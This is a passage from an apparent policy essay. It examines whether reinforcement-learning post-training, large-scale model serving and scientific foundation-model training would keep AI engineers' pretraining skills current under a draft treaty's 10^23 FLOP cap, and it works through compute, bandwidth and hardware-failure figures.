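2. A checking program scored each of the 768 answers, +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong.
3. The software subtracted the average score for that problem. If four of the 16 answers were right, the average was −0.5, so a right answer ended up with +1.5 and a wrong one with −0.5.
4. The trainers shifted the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
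5. The trainers sent the new weights to the generators.

The generators do not stop for this. They switch to the new weights in the middle of an answer and carry on, so the trainers often learn from text that an older version of the model wrote. To correct for that, they multiply each token's effect by a ratio:

ratio = probability under the trainers' weights / probability when the generator wrote the token

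If a generator gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainers' newer weights give it 0.60, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.2. Khatri and colleagues cap this ratio so that no single token can dominate an update.

*Libtt* (2026) describes a small run in which four chips trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on school mathematics. Towards the end, each round took 48 seconds to generate answers, 21 to calculate probabilities, 50 to update the weights and 1.6 to send them. After 90 rounds, or about three hours, the model's score had risen from 58% to 73%.

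With large models, generation becomes the largest use of resources, as the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes for large-scale reinforcement learning on a mixture-of-experts model. Sending the weights also becomes harder, though *WeightBridge* (2026) cites a system that does it in four seconds for GLM-5.2, a large open model. If the model is learning to act as an agent, each attempt also needs a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where it can run commands. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI used 51 million sandboxes for its Kimi K3 model, according to Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

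### What it shares with pretraining

In reinforcement learning, the machines that update the model's weights do much the same work as a pretraining cluster. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same training software for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and adding separate generation software and a program to coordinate the machines for the latter. People who maintain such a system therefore also maintain much of the code that a new pretraining run would need.

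The generators are more like a serving cluster. For A.X K2, the engineers split the attention layers across eight chips in training but gave each generator chip its own copy, which removed one of the exchanges between chips in every layer. They divided the experts the same way for training and generation so that new weights would fit easily.

Khatri and colleagues used only 16 of their 80 chips as trainers. With the same division, a cluster of 8,000 chips would give practice in running a tightly coupled job on 1,600. Breakdowns also matter less on the generators. If one fails, it loses the answers it was writing and the others continue, whereas a broken trainer can stop all updates, as in pretraining.

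Some post-training faults have no equivalent in pretraining. Generators and trainers run different software and round numbers differently, so they calculate slightly different probabilities even from identical weights. This causes errors in the ratio between the two probabilities that look like real changes in the model. In one of Khatri and colleagues' recipes, more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the projected best score from 52% to 61%. The A.X K2 engineers avoided this problem by using the same 8-bit format for generation and training.

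Answers can also keep getting longer. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 chip-hours, by which time the software was cutting off more than 10% of answers for length. Separately, when the batches were small, the model kept improving on held-out problems of the kind it trained on but stopped improving on other tests, so an engineer who watched only the main curve would have thought the run was going well.

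### Forecasting a run

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GB200-hours on finding out whether early results predict later ones. They fitted this curve:

R = S + (A − S) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after C chip-hours. S is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches. M is the compute at which it has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at 1.7, the value for the longest run, the model makes 76% of its gain by two times M and 98% by ten times M.

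That run trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second, with a ceiling of 64.5%. The method also worked on a larger mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active weights (the ones it uses for each token), which outperformed the smaller one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some recipes that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings.

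Pretraining teams make similar forecasts, but the skill only partly carries over. This curve describes one model trained for longer, so it cannot predict how a bigger model will perform. The type of formula that pretraining teams normally use also failed, because when fitted to the first half of the long run, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

### How large post-training has become

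DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, used 100,000 H800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put that at 3.75% of the pretraining compute. They also report that reinforcement learning compute increased about tenfold or more from OpenAI's o1 to o3 and from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

At least one company has since gone past parity. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model took more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). The article claims the same is now true at frontier laboratories generally, but Cursor's disclosure covers only one model. Scale AI, which supplies training data to several big developers, says it now works mostly on reinforcement learning (Kantrowitz, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement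 Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's newest model as Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", but gives no figure.

MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP fits the practice of early 2025 much better than today's. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an earlier Moonshot model, unrelated to the K2 models from Abu Dhabi, with 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion training tokens. Its pretraining therefore took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If Moonshot had used as much compute for reinforcement learning, it would have exceeded MIRI's limit about thirtyfold.

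### What 10^23 FLOP allows

By the usual rule of six FLOP per active weight for each token, 10^23 FLOP covers about 520 billion tokens for a model with 32 billion active weights:

10^23 / (6 × 32 × 10^9) = 5.2 × 10^11

The model must first generate those tokens, which takes about two FLOP per active weight per token because it only runs forwards. Calculating the probabilities separately, as in the *Libtt* run, adds another two. Teams also throw away some of what they generate. For example, if all 16 answers to a problem get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

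| What counts towards the limit | Trained tokens, 32 billion active weights | Trained tokens, 104 billion active weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 520 billion | 160 billion |
| Training and generation, with every token used once | 390 billion | 120 billion |
| The same, plus a separate probability calculation | 310 billion | 96 billion |
| The same, but with only one generated token in ten used | 110 billion | 34 billion |

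The right-hand column applies to Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. The numbers exclude the extra compute that attention needs for very long texts, so the real allowances would be somewhat smaller.

The same limit could allow nearly five times as much training, depending on what counts toward it. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's weights, and give reinforcement learning as an example. The natural reading is that generation during reinforcement learning counts. But their rule for counting FLOP does not mention generated tokens, and a company could argue that its generators are only serving a model, which the draft does not limit.

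If the company won that argument, the limit would restrict very little. Its engineers could generate 100 tokens for every one they trained on, keeping only the best answers. To train on the full 520 billion tokens, they would generate 52 trillion, which alone would take 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as the whole training of DeepSeek-V3. A treaty should therefore state that all generation for a training run counts, including discarded answers. Inspectors would still need a way to tell machines generating training data from those serving users.

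The draft counts every operation in full even when the chips use 8-bit numbers, so a team gains no allowance by generating in a lower-precision format. But it leaves a loophole, because the limit applies to each run and the training rules do not add up successive runs on the same model. A team could finish one run of 10^23 FLOP and apply to start another from where it ended, though American and Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve the second run.

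One post-training run at the limit of 10^23 FLOP could take as much chip time as the largest lawful pretraining run, although the pretraining limit is ten times higher. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach only 5% to 20% of their theoretical speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pretraining. At the reinforcement learning rates, the post-training run would take 6,000 to 23,000 H100-days, while the pretraining run would take about 11,600 under MIRI's more optimistic assumptions. At $2 per chip-hour, the post-training run would cost $300,000 to $1.1 million, and at Meta's failure rate the team would see three to 11 interruptions.

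Under the same assumptions, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used between 2 × 10^22 and 7 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would have been lawful with approval. Khatri and colleagues' longest run works out to about 5 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so a team bound by the draft could repeat most, and perhaps all, of their study. However, the draft's whitelist also covers reinforcement learning methods, so the inspectors would have to accept each recipe.

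Current agent training probably would not fit under the compute cap. If each of Kimi K3's 51 million sandboxes produced 10,000 tokens of training text (the token count is invented), training on that text would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting the compute needed to generate it.

### Practising on a model the team could not have built

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion for each token. If Moonshot trained the base model on as many tokens as Kimi K2, pretraining took about 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's cap. An engineer whose country had never trained a model close to that size could still work on this one.

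The draft would allow some of this work without approval. A budget of 10^22 FLOP is enough to generate 12 billion tokens and train K3.1 Pro on them. At 10,000 tokens per answer, that is 1.2 million answers, or about 1,500 rounds of the size Khatri and colleagues used.

The team would still need a large cluster. The weights take up 5.6 terabytes in 16-bit form, which fills the memory of 70 H100s. Updating all the weights with a standard method takes roughly 16 bytes each, or 45 terabytes, so the team would need at least 560 H100s, plus more for the generators. It would have to divide the model among dozens of servers, and small models don't provide practice at this.

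Many teams avoid the expense by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026), a privacy study, trained adapters for two very large open models, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each round used only 256 answers of at most 512 tokens. The best learning rate for both models was eight times the best rate for a model with 8 billion weights, even though larger models usually need lower rates in pretraining. A researcher could not have learned that from small models alone. But training an adapter takes far less memory and much less traffic between chips than training all the weights, so it gives less practice with a big training job.

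Moonshot also published some of its tools. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* lists MoonEP for traffic between experts, FlashKDA for fast attention and AgentEnv for sandboxes. Moonshot did not publish the training data, and Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that nobody can reproduce the model from scratch without it. A team that downloads everything gets a frontier-scale model and good software for running it, but no practice at assembling the trillions of tokens it was trained on.

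### Is post-training now the core skill?

OpenAI's recent history is good evidence that post-training an existing model is frontier work. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training produced all its gains for 18 months. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that across the industry in the same period, reasoning training for a time gave gains comparable to those from bigger pretraining runs at a tiny fraction of the cost.

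Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more recent example. Moonshot built it without pretraining a new base model and reports that it scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. If most progress now comes from post-training existing models, a cap that stops only pretraining would leave the most valuable engineers doing their normal jobs.

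The counterargument is that post-training eventually needs a better base model. SemiAnalysis also says that OpenAI had to fix problems with pretraining before it could use it to make progress again. According to Neurohive, Kimi K3's developers observed that open models had stayed at around a trillion weights while reinforcement learning methods kept improving. They warned that models of that size would start to hit a ceiling, so they trained a base model with 2.8 trillion weights. Khatri and colleagues' results also suggest that the base model matters, since their larger model had a much higher ceiling.

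Reinforcement learning is also inefficient. A model gets one score for an answer of thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining gives it feedback on every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that this is a serious obstacle to further scaling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data on scaling are limited and that efficiency has probably improved a lot since o1 and o3. Even if Epoch AI is right, a more efficient method can still be limited by the base model.

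People who only do post-training also get no experience with problems that the base model's builders have already solved. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 896 experts in most of its layers and uses 16 of them for each token. During pretraining, a few experts can receive most of the tokens while the rest stop learning. Codepointer explains that the usual remedy, raising or lowering each expert's likelihood of selection by a fixed amount after every step, works too slowly or overshoots with so many experts. Moonshot's engineers devised a way to calculate the right adjustment from a single batch. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 starts with experts that already work, so they don't need to learn how to balance them.

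Kimi K2 is similar. Moonshot pretrained it without a single loss spike, partly by changing the update rule to keep attention scores from growing too large. A team that post-trains it can benefit from that stability for years without learning how to produce it. The team may find weaknesses that it cannot fix. Aakanksha Chowdhery, who led pretraining for Google's PaLM model, argues in TWIML AI's *Rethinking Pre-Training for Agentic AI with Aakanksha Chowdhery* (2025) that better agents will require changes to attention, training objectives and data in pretraining itself.

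OpenAI's experience is the closest thing to a real test of whether post-training maintains pretraining skills. The company had some of the world's best post-training engineers and still fell behind on pretraining. But it never stopped pretraining altogether, so its troubles may have had little to do with lost practice. Its pretraining loss then fell unusually fast in 2026, which suggests that a strong laboratory can recover quickly when it has the chips and is free to use them.

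Post-training therefore preserves most of the skill needed to improve a model that a state already has, but much less of the skill needed to build a bigger one. A state that broke the cap might not need a bigger model, however. If it instead gave an existing model 100 times the permitted amount of reinforcement learning, its engineers would already have practised nearly every part of the job.

### The verdict on post-training

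| Job | Does reinforcement learning on a very large model exercise it? |
|---|---|
| Preparing data | Partly. Engineers write problems and scoring rules, and rarely clean trillions of tokens |
| Choosing architecture and settings | Mostly settings |
| Predicting results from smaller runs | Partly. The curves are different and describe a single model |
| Splitting a model across chips | Largely, if the team updates all the weights. Much less with adapters |
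| Keeping the arithmetic stable | Largely, with the extra problem of matching generators to trainers |
| Recovering from hardware faults | Partly. Most failures hit generators, which are easy to replace |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, up to the limit |
| Evaluation | Yes |
| Deciding when to stop or roll back | Partly. A whole run costs about a million dollars at most |

Developers sometimes change an existing model's architecture. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Moonshot replaced some of Kimi K3's attention layers with a type that needs less compute when it made K3.1 Pro. Engineers can therefore practise changing a finished design, though they still start from one that works.

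On the four-question test, reinforcement learning and evaluation involve the same task as frontier training, while the rest of the work is only partly the same. The model can be full-sized, but only the trainers are tightly coupled. Errors often look different from those in pretraining and usually do less damage.

Post-training is much more likely than small-model training to give the right people frequent enough practice. Companies would want to keep improving the models they sell, and a cap would leave them few other ways to do so, so they would have good reason to put their best engineers on this work. A pretraining specialist who moved to post-training would keep using much of the same code on the same machines. New recruits would learn that code too, but after ten years under a cap, some of the most experienced people on the team might never have trained a large model from scratch.

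## Serving very large models

The generators in a reinforcement learning system produce text continuously, and so does a company that serves customers, on a much larger scale. A compute cap does not limit how much text the company generates for them. DeepSeek's *Day 6* gives figures for one day of the company's service in February 2025, when it was running DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1. In 24 hours the service received 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion. It had cached results for 342 billion of the input tokens, so it had to process 434 billion tokens of input and output. At two FLOP per active weight for each token, that is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, serving the models, which does not change their weights, used about as much compute each month as MIRI's cap allows for a whole training run.

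### How DeepSeek served one model

DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H800s. Most of them belong to the experts. Each layer has 256, and the router chooses eight for every token. An answer takes shape like this:

1. A balancing program sends the user's request to a group of 32 chips, which read the whole prompt at once.
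2. Those chips store intermediate results for every token, called the KV cache, so that nothing has to calculate them again.
3. A second group of 144 chips, in 18 servers, takes over and writes the answer one token at a time. Each chip has its own copy of the attention layers but only two of each layer's experts, plus one shared expert that every token uses.
4. At each layer, the chip sends the token to whichever chips hold the chosen experts, and they send their results back.
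5. After the last layer, the software picks the next token, adds it to the answer and starts again.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) describes the same division in large services generally. Each copy of the attention layers handles its own batch of requests, and only the experts' work crosses between chips.

The group is so wide because experts run efficiently only when each one processes many tokens at once. A chip takes about as long to read an expert's weights from memory for one token as for 32. Each token uses eight of the 256 experts, so each expert processes an average of one token in 32, and the group needs 1,024 tokens in progress for experts to average 32 each. Popular experts receive more tokens than average, and the rest of the group has to wait for them to finish. DeepSeek therefore keeps 32 extra copies of experts in each group. It also splits every batch in two so that the chips can process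 one half while data for the other half is sent between them.

The caches also take up a lot of memory. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives their size as 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. At the service's average length of 4,989 tokens, each conversation's cache takes about 350 megabytes, and would take 2.6 gigabytes with Meta's design.

Services in 2026 still use this approach on newer machines. SemiAnalysis tested DeepSeek-V4 on racks of 72 linked GB200 chips, with separate groups of chips for reading and writing and the experts spread across many chips. The traffic has changed more, and long sessions with AI agents now dominate it, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026). In their benchmark of such sessions, more than 95% of the input is already in the cache, compared with 56% for DeepSeek in 2025. Serving engineers probably now spend more of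 their time storing and moving caches, a skill that pretraining doesn't use.

### What carries over to pretraining

| | Serving | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between chips | Tokens travel to experts and back | The same, then error signals make the trip in reverse and the chips pool their updates |
| Chip software | Fast low-precision multiplication, forwards only | The same multiplication, forwards and backwards |
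| Monitoring | Waiting times, overloaded chips, dead machines | Dead machines, the loss, the size of the gradients |
| Repair | Send requests elsewhere and reload fixed weights | Replace the machine and return to a checkpoint |
| Contents of memory | Weights and caches | Weights, gradients, records of past updates, intermediate results |
| Saved work | Caches, which the system can rebuild from the text | Checkpoints, which hold weeks of training |
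| Chips that must keep in step | One group | The whole cluster |

Much of the code DeepSeek has published is used for both training and serving. Its communication library, DeepEP, has one set of routines for both training and reading prompts, and another for writing answers. Its 8-bit multiplication code is used in both training and serving, as is its file system, which loads training data, saves checkpoints and looks up caches. An engineer who maintained these three tools for a service would also be maintaining a good part of a training system. DualPipe, which schedules the forward and backward passes, is only for training.

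Serving is harder than training in one respect, because it can involve spreading a model's experts over more chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in training and 144 in serving. The American company Arcee kept each layer's experts within a single eight-chip server when it trained its largest model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). But Arcee still had to make all 2,048 chips finish each training step together, which serving doesn't require.

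Arcee's run also shows how serving could keep people current with new hardware. The B300 was new, and early test versions of PyTorch, the standard AI software, did not fully support it. Later test versions did but ran more slowly. A serving company has similar problems whenever it buys a new generation of chips. Under a cap that did not restrict chip design, its engineers would keep learning each generation's faults, at least for the forward half of the calculation. The MIRI draft restricts research into better AI chips, so under that agreement they would have few or no new generations to learn.

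The backward half of training fills memory with data that a service never stores. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes Nvidia's training software, which had to cut the memory needed to train DeepSeek-V3 from 199.5 gigabytes per chip to under 80. Its methods include discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, keeping the records of past updates at lower precision, and moving data to the server's ordinary memory. The software can also reload a checkpoint onto a cluster that divides the model differently. Someone could run an excellent service for ten years without needing any of these techniques.

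### Why a broken chip does less harm

When a chip fails during pretraining, all the others soon need a result that will never arrive, and the run stops.

In a service, a chip failure stops only the group that the chip belongs to. One of DeepSeek's 18-server groups was about 6% of its fleet at the busiest hour, and new requests could go to the other groups. But one failed chip can still stop its whole group, just as it can stop a whole training run. *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that with standard software, a single failed chip took the whole group out of service for 348 seconds. That software can't change its list of chips after it starts, so it has to reload the model and repeat the rest of its setup.

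They built a system that can edit the list while it runs. It marks the dead chip as inactive and looks for the missing experts, first on the chips that need them, then on other chips, and finally in the servers' main memory. The group resumed work with less capacity after an 11-second pause, and paused for another eight seconds when the repaired chip rejoined. Requests in progress when the chip failed were lost, and users had to resend them. In normal operation, the system was at most 4.4% slower than the standard software.

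Restoring an expert from an old copy works in serving because a finished model's weights never change, but in training a copy is out of date after one step. Serving engineers who get very good at this kind of fast repair are therefore learning a method that a pretraining team could not use without changing it.

Serving would still give staff plenty of practice at finding and replacing bad machines, easily the best of any permitted work discussed so far. DeepSeek's service used 1,814 chips on average. At the failure rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 training, a fleet of that size would have about 26 failures a month, compared with five in the largest pretraining run under MIRI's cap.

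### How much of this work there is

The volume of serving is enormous and growing quickly. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. The estimate uses an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains. Newer chips have improved faster on those than on arithmetic, so a good part of the growth comes from better hardware and would not have required more engineers.

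Companies seldom say how many of their chips serve customers, but total chip counts give a rough idea. Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Epoch AI, there were about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, enough to fill 47,000 racks of 72. Some of these chips train models, but a cap would shift many of them to serving.

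The total number of chips in a serving fleet is a poor measure of how much practice engineers get with tightly coupled machines. A fleet of a million chips, divided into groups the size of DeepSeek's, would be about 7,000 separate machines of 144 chips each. Doubling the fleet would give engineers more groups to look after but wouldn't make any group larger.

The work is also unevenly spread across countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the American share of the computing capacity installed since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. This gap may matter less than it seems, because DeepSeek learned to run one of the most advanced services of its time on 2,224 chips at peak.

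### What slower links would do

Article VII of the MIRI draft would let inspectors restrict the bandwidth between chips (how much data they can exchange per second). Scher and colleagues expect that chips joined by slow cables could still run old models but not train new ones. Judging by DeepSeek's figures, that expectation seems too simple for a model with many experts.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* works out how fast such a model could possibly write. Suppose each chip handles 32 tokens at a time. Every token goes to nine experts as a list of about 7,000 numbers, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back:

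32 × 9 × 7,000 × (1 + 2) = 6 million bytes

A link of 50 gigabytes per second carries that data in 121 microseconds. The two half-batches take turns, which doubles the time per layer, and the model has 61 layers, so each new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds. The last two rows of the table below repeat the calculation for slower links.

| Bandwidth per chip | Fastest possible writing speed for each user |
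|---|---|
| 900 GB per second (inside a 72-chip rack) | 1,200 tokens per second |
| 50 GB per second (between servers) | 67 |
| 5 GB per second | 7 |
| 1 GB per second | 1.4 |

DeepSeek's users got 20 to 22 tokens per second, which by this calculation requires at least 15 gigabytes per second. A limit of 5 gigabytes per second would have been far too low for the service as DeepSeek had built it.

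Training DeepSeek-V3 did not need much more traffic between chips than serving it. In training, each chip processed about 1,500 tokens per second, and data for each token was sent to its experts twice, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, which carries the error signals. That makes about 3,000 sends per second. In serving, data for each token was sent only once, and a chip handled 1,850 tokens per second when generating answers and about 4,000 when processing prompts, excluding cached text. The comparison is rough, because training also has to pool the weight updates, and DeepSeek reduced training traffic by limiting how many servers each token could be sent to. But it suggests that a limit on traffic tight enough to cripple this kind of training would also cripple this kind of serving.

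Operators would then have to keep each copy of the model within a group of chips that still had fast links. One server with eight 96-gigabyte chips can hold DeepSeek-V3's weights. For larger models, inspectors could leave the links inside a 72-chip rack untouched and slow only the links between racks. If each chip equals about 2.5 H100s, an isolated rack would need about two months to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP and about 176 years to complete a frontier training run of 10^27 FLOP.

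This would separate the two kinds of work much more than the cap does. Engineers could still practise dividing a model among the 72 chips of a rack, but they would lose the network between racks, where they now learn to steer traffic around a congested switch or find a bad cable that is slowing everything down. After ten years of staff turnover, a serving company might have nobody who had ever made 10,000 chips work on one job. Running scientific supercomputers would still require that skill, but the people who do it are usually not the ones who serve AI models.

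Slow links would also give engineers a reason to invent training methods that need less communication. If they succeeded, limiting link speed would no longer prevent training while allowing serving, so Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into distributed methods that would allow dangerous training outside monitored facilities.

The draft would also let inspectors limit how fast chips may calculate. The H20, a slower Nvidia chip made for China, gives an idea of the effect. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against 1,979 trillion for the H800, according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025). The payments company Ant Group nevertheless runs DeepSeek's models on very large numbers of H20s, and each server writes 5,700 tokens per second. DeepSeek's H800 servers wrote 14,800 with conversations of similar length. The H20 is nearly seven times slower at arithmetic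 but only 2.6 times slower at writing answers. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's training on 2,048 H20s would take about a year instead of 55 days. A limit like this would make training much slower but leave the engineers' daily work almost unchanged, so it would erode their skills far less than slow cables would.

### Is a serving fleet a training cluster on standby?

Some people would argue that the missing pieces matter little, because a company with thousands of linked chips and a staff that runs them every day could switch to training almost at once. The best evidence for this is DeepSeek, which used all its servers for customer requests during the day and moved some to research and training at night, when demand fell. On average the service used 51 fewer servers than at its peak, which freed about 410 chips. That is slightly more than the 390 H100s that the largest ordinary run under MIRI's draft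 would need for a month. A company could therefore keep practising the switch under the cap, if inspectors approved the runs.

But DeepSeek already had a training team when it made its nightly switch. The switch shows that the machines and software convert easily, but not that people who had only served models for five years could start a large run by themselves. I guess they could get the chips communicating within days, but they would also have to choose the data and settings, and then diagnose any jumps in the loss.

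Much of the everyday skill is also built into software that anyone can download. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that the open-source program SGLang, running on 96 rented H100s, matched the performance of DeepSeek's own service about nine weeks after DeepSeek described it. SGLang and a rival program, vLLM, could run DeepSeek-V4 on Nvidia chips as soon as it came out, and SemiAnalysis found that most of the published set-ups worked without major problems. The few people who write these programs get excellent practice, but a company that installs them may learn little about how they work.

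The standby argument therefore mostly holds for the machines, unless inspectors slow the links. It also holds for the engineers who maintain networks and chip software, but not for the people who decide what to train and how.

### The verdict on serving

| Job | Does serving a very large model exercise it? |
|---|---|
| Preparing data | No |
| Choosing architecture and settings | Hardly. Engineers learn which designs are cheap to run |
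| Predicting results from smaller runs | No |
| Splitting a model across chips | Largely, but forwards only. With slow links, only inside a rack |
| Keeping the arithmetic stable | Partly. The number formats are the same, but errors cannot build up in fixed weights |
| Recovering from hardware faults | Largely for finding and replacing machines, hardly for checkpoints and restarts |
| Reinforcement learning | The generators only |
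| Evaluation | Slightly. Engineers check that faster software has not made the answers worse |
| Deciding when to stop or roll back | No |

On the four-question test, serving is the same task as frontier training for only two of the nine jobs, splitting a model across chips and dealing with broken hardware, and only for part of each. The models are full-sized and the fleets are huge, but the chips are coupled only within groups of perhaps 144. Serving errors show up within seconds as slow or missing answers and lose the company customers, whereas a pretraining mistake can stay hidden for weeks and then waste weeks of work.

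Of the kinds of work the cap permits, serving gives the most frequent practice, because it never stops and companies will pay good engineers to do it. But it keeps the wrong half of the team in practice. Network and chip-software specialists would stay close to frontier standard as long as the links between machines stayed fast. A pretraining researcher who moved to a serving team would stay familiar with the cluster but gradually lose almost all their other training skills.

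## Training scientific models

That researcher would keep far more of their skills in a laboratory that trains models of proteins, genomes or the weather. These scientific foundation models learn by prediction, as language models do, and the largest need thousands of chips. They are also the easiest AI work to defend politically. A model that reads only DNA cannot write software or make plans, so a treaty that banned it would give up medical benefits and do little to prevent superintelligence. (Such a model could help someone design a pathogen, but that danger needs its own rules.)

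### What the draft says about science

In the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, Article VIII allows research on specific applications, including scientific discovery, if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Only Article IV makes exceptions to the FLOP cap, however, and its list includes medical technology but not science. To exceed the cap, a weather model would have to qualify as one of the other activities that the technical body's director judges safe.

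Article IV can also give runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP a presumption of approval, which would be enough for most scientists. The whitelist of training methods also applies to carve-outs, so a team with an unusual architecture would still need the technical body to add it to the list.

### How large the scientific runs are

Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute and Nvidia, has 40 billion weights and was trained using more than 2,000 H100s. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its training data contained about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, from more than 128,000 genomes. Each nucleotide is one token, so by the usual rule of thumb, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the cap.

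ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, has 98 billion weights. The company put its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the cap. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) gives its training data as 771 billion tokens, about a twentieth of what Llama 3 used. One pass through that data would take 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so training must have included more than two passes.

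Weather models are much smaller. Microsoft's Aurora has 1.3 billion weights and trained for about two and a half weeks on 32 A100s, the generation of chips before the H100.

| Model | Weights | Training compute | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (weather) | 1.3 billion | At most 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP | Lawful, perhaps without approval |
| NTv3 (genomes) | 650 million | About 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP or less | Lawful with approval, or without it if under 10^22 |
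| ESM3 (proteins) | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden without a carve-out |
| Evo 2 (genomes) | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden without a carve-out |

The Aurora figure assumes that the chips ran at their full theoretical speed, which they never do. The NTv3 figure is for one pass through the 9 trillion base pairs that *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) reports, and would be lower if each token covers several base pairs.

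A low-FLOP training job can still use many chips. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's ORBIT-2, which adds fine detail to coarse climate data, has up to 10 billion weights. In speed tests it ran on 65,536 of the Frontier supercomputer's processors and reached 4.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, a job would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 40 minutes and the cap in less than three days. So a climate team could practise running jobs on tens of thousands of processors, but only in short bursts.

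Scientists would lose little today if negotiators allowed no exceptions to the cap. A version of Evo 2 with 18 billion weights could have trained on the same data within 10^24 FLOP, and ESM3 would have had to be about 7% smaller. The case for an exception therefore rests mostly on models that nobody has trained yet.

### How close the engineering is

Cai and colleagues explain that the architecture and vocabulary of biological models come from language models. In one common method, the software hides some of a protein's amino acids and the model fills them in. Evo 2 predicts the next nucleotide, as a language model predicts the next word.

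Training scientific models goes wrong in the same ways as training language models. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) describes training transformers with a billion weights on DNA. At a learning rate of 0.0003, they consistently diverged at around step 10,000, and the researchers had to cut the rate to a tenth. Low-precision arithmetic also causes problems. *Accuracy is not compatibility* (2026) found that two saved versions of Evo 2, a genome model, depend on how one particular 8-bit multiplication is done. An engineer who learned to look for that kind of fault in a genome model would know to look for it in a language model.

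Scaling forecasts also work much the same way for scientific models as for language models. *dnaHNet* (2026) trained more than 100 DNA models at fixed budgets between 4 × 10^18 and 8 × 10^19 FLOP and fitted curves to the results. It found that the best ratio of data to weights differs from the standard one for text. A genome specialist who moved to language models would have to fit new constants but would already know how.

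Scientific models and language models are trained with much of the same software. BioNeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for biology, includes a version of Evo 2 and builds on the same Megatron code that companies use to train language models. But neither Evo 2 nor ESM3 is a mixture of experts, so their engineers got no practice at balancing hundreds of experts or routing tokens between servers, which was some of the hardest work on DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models.

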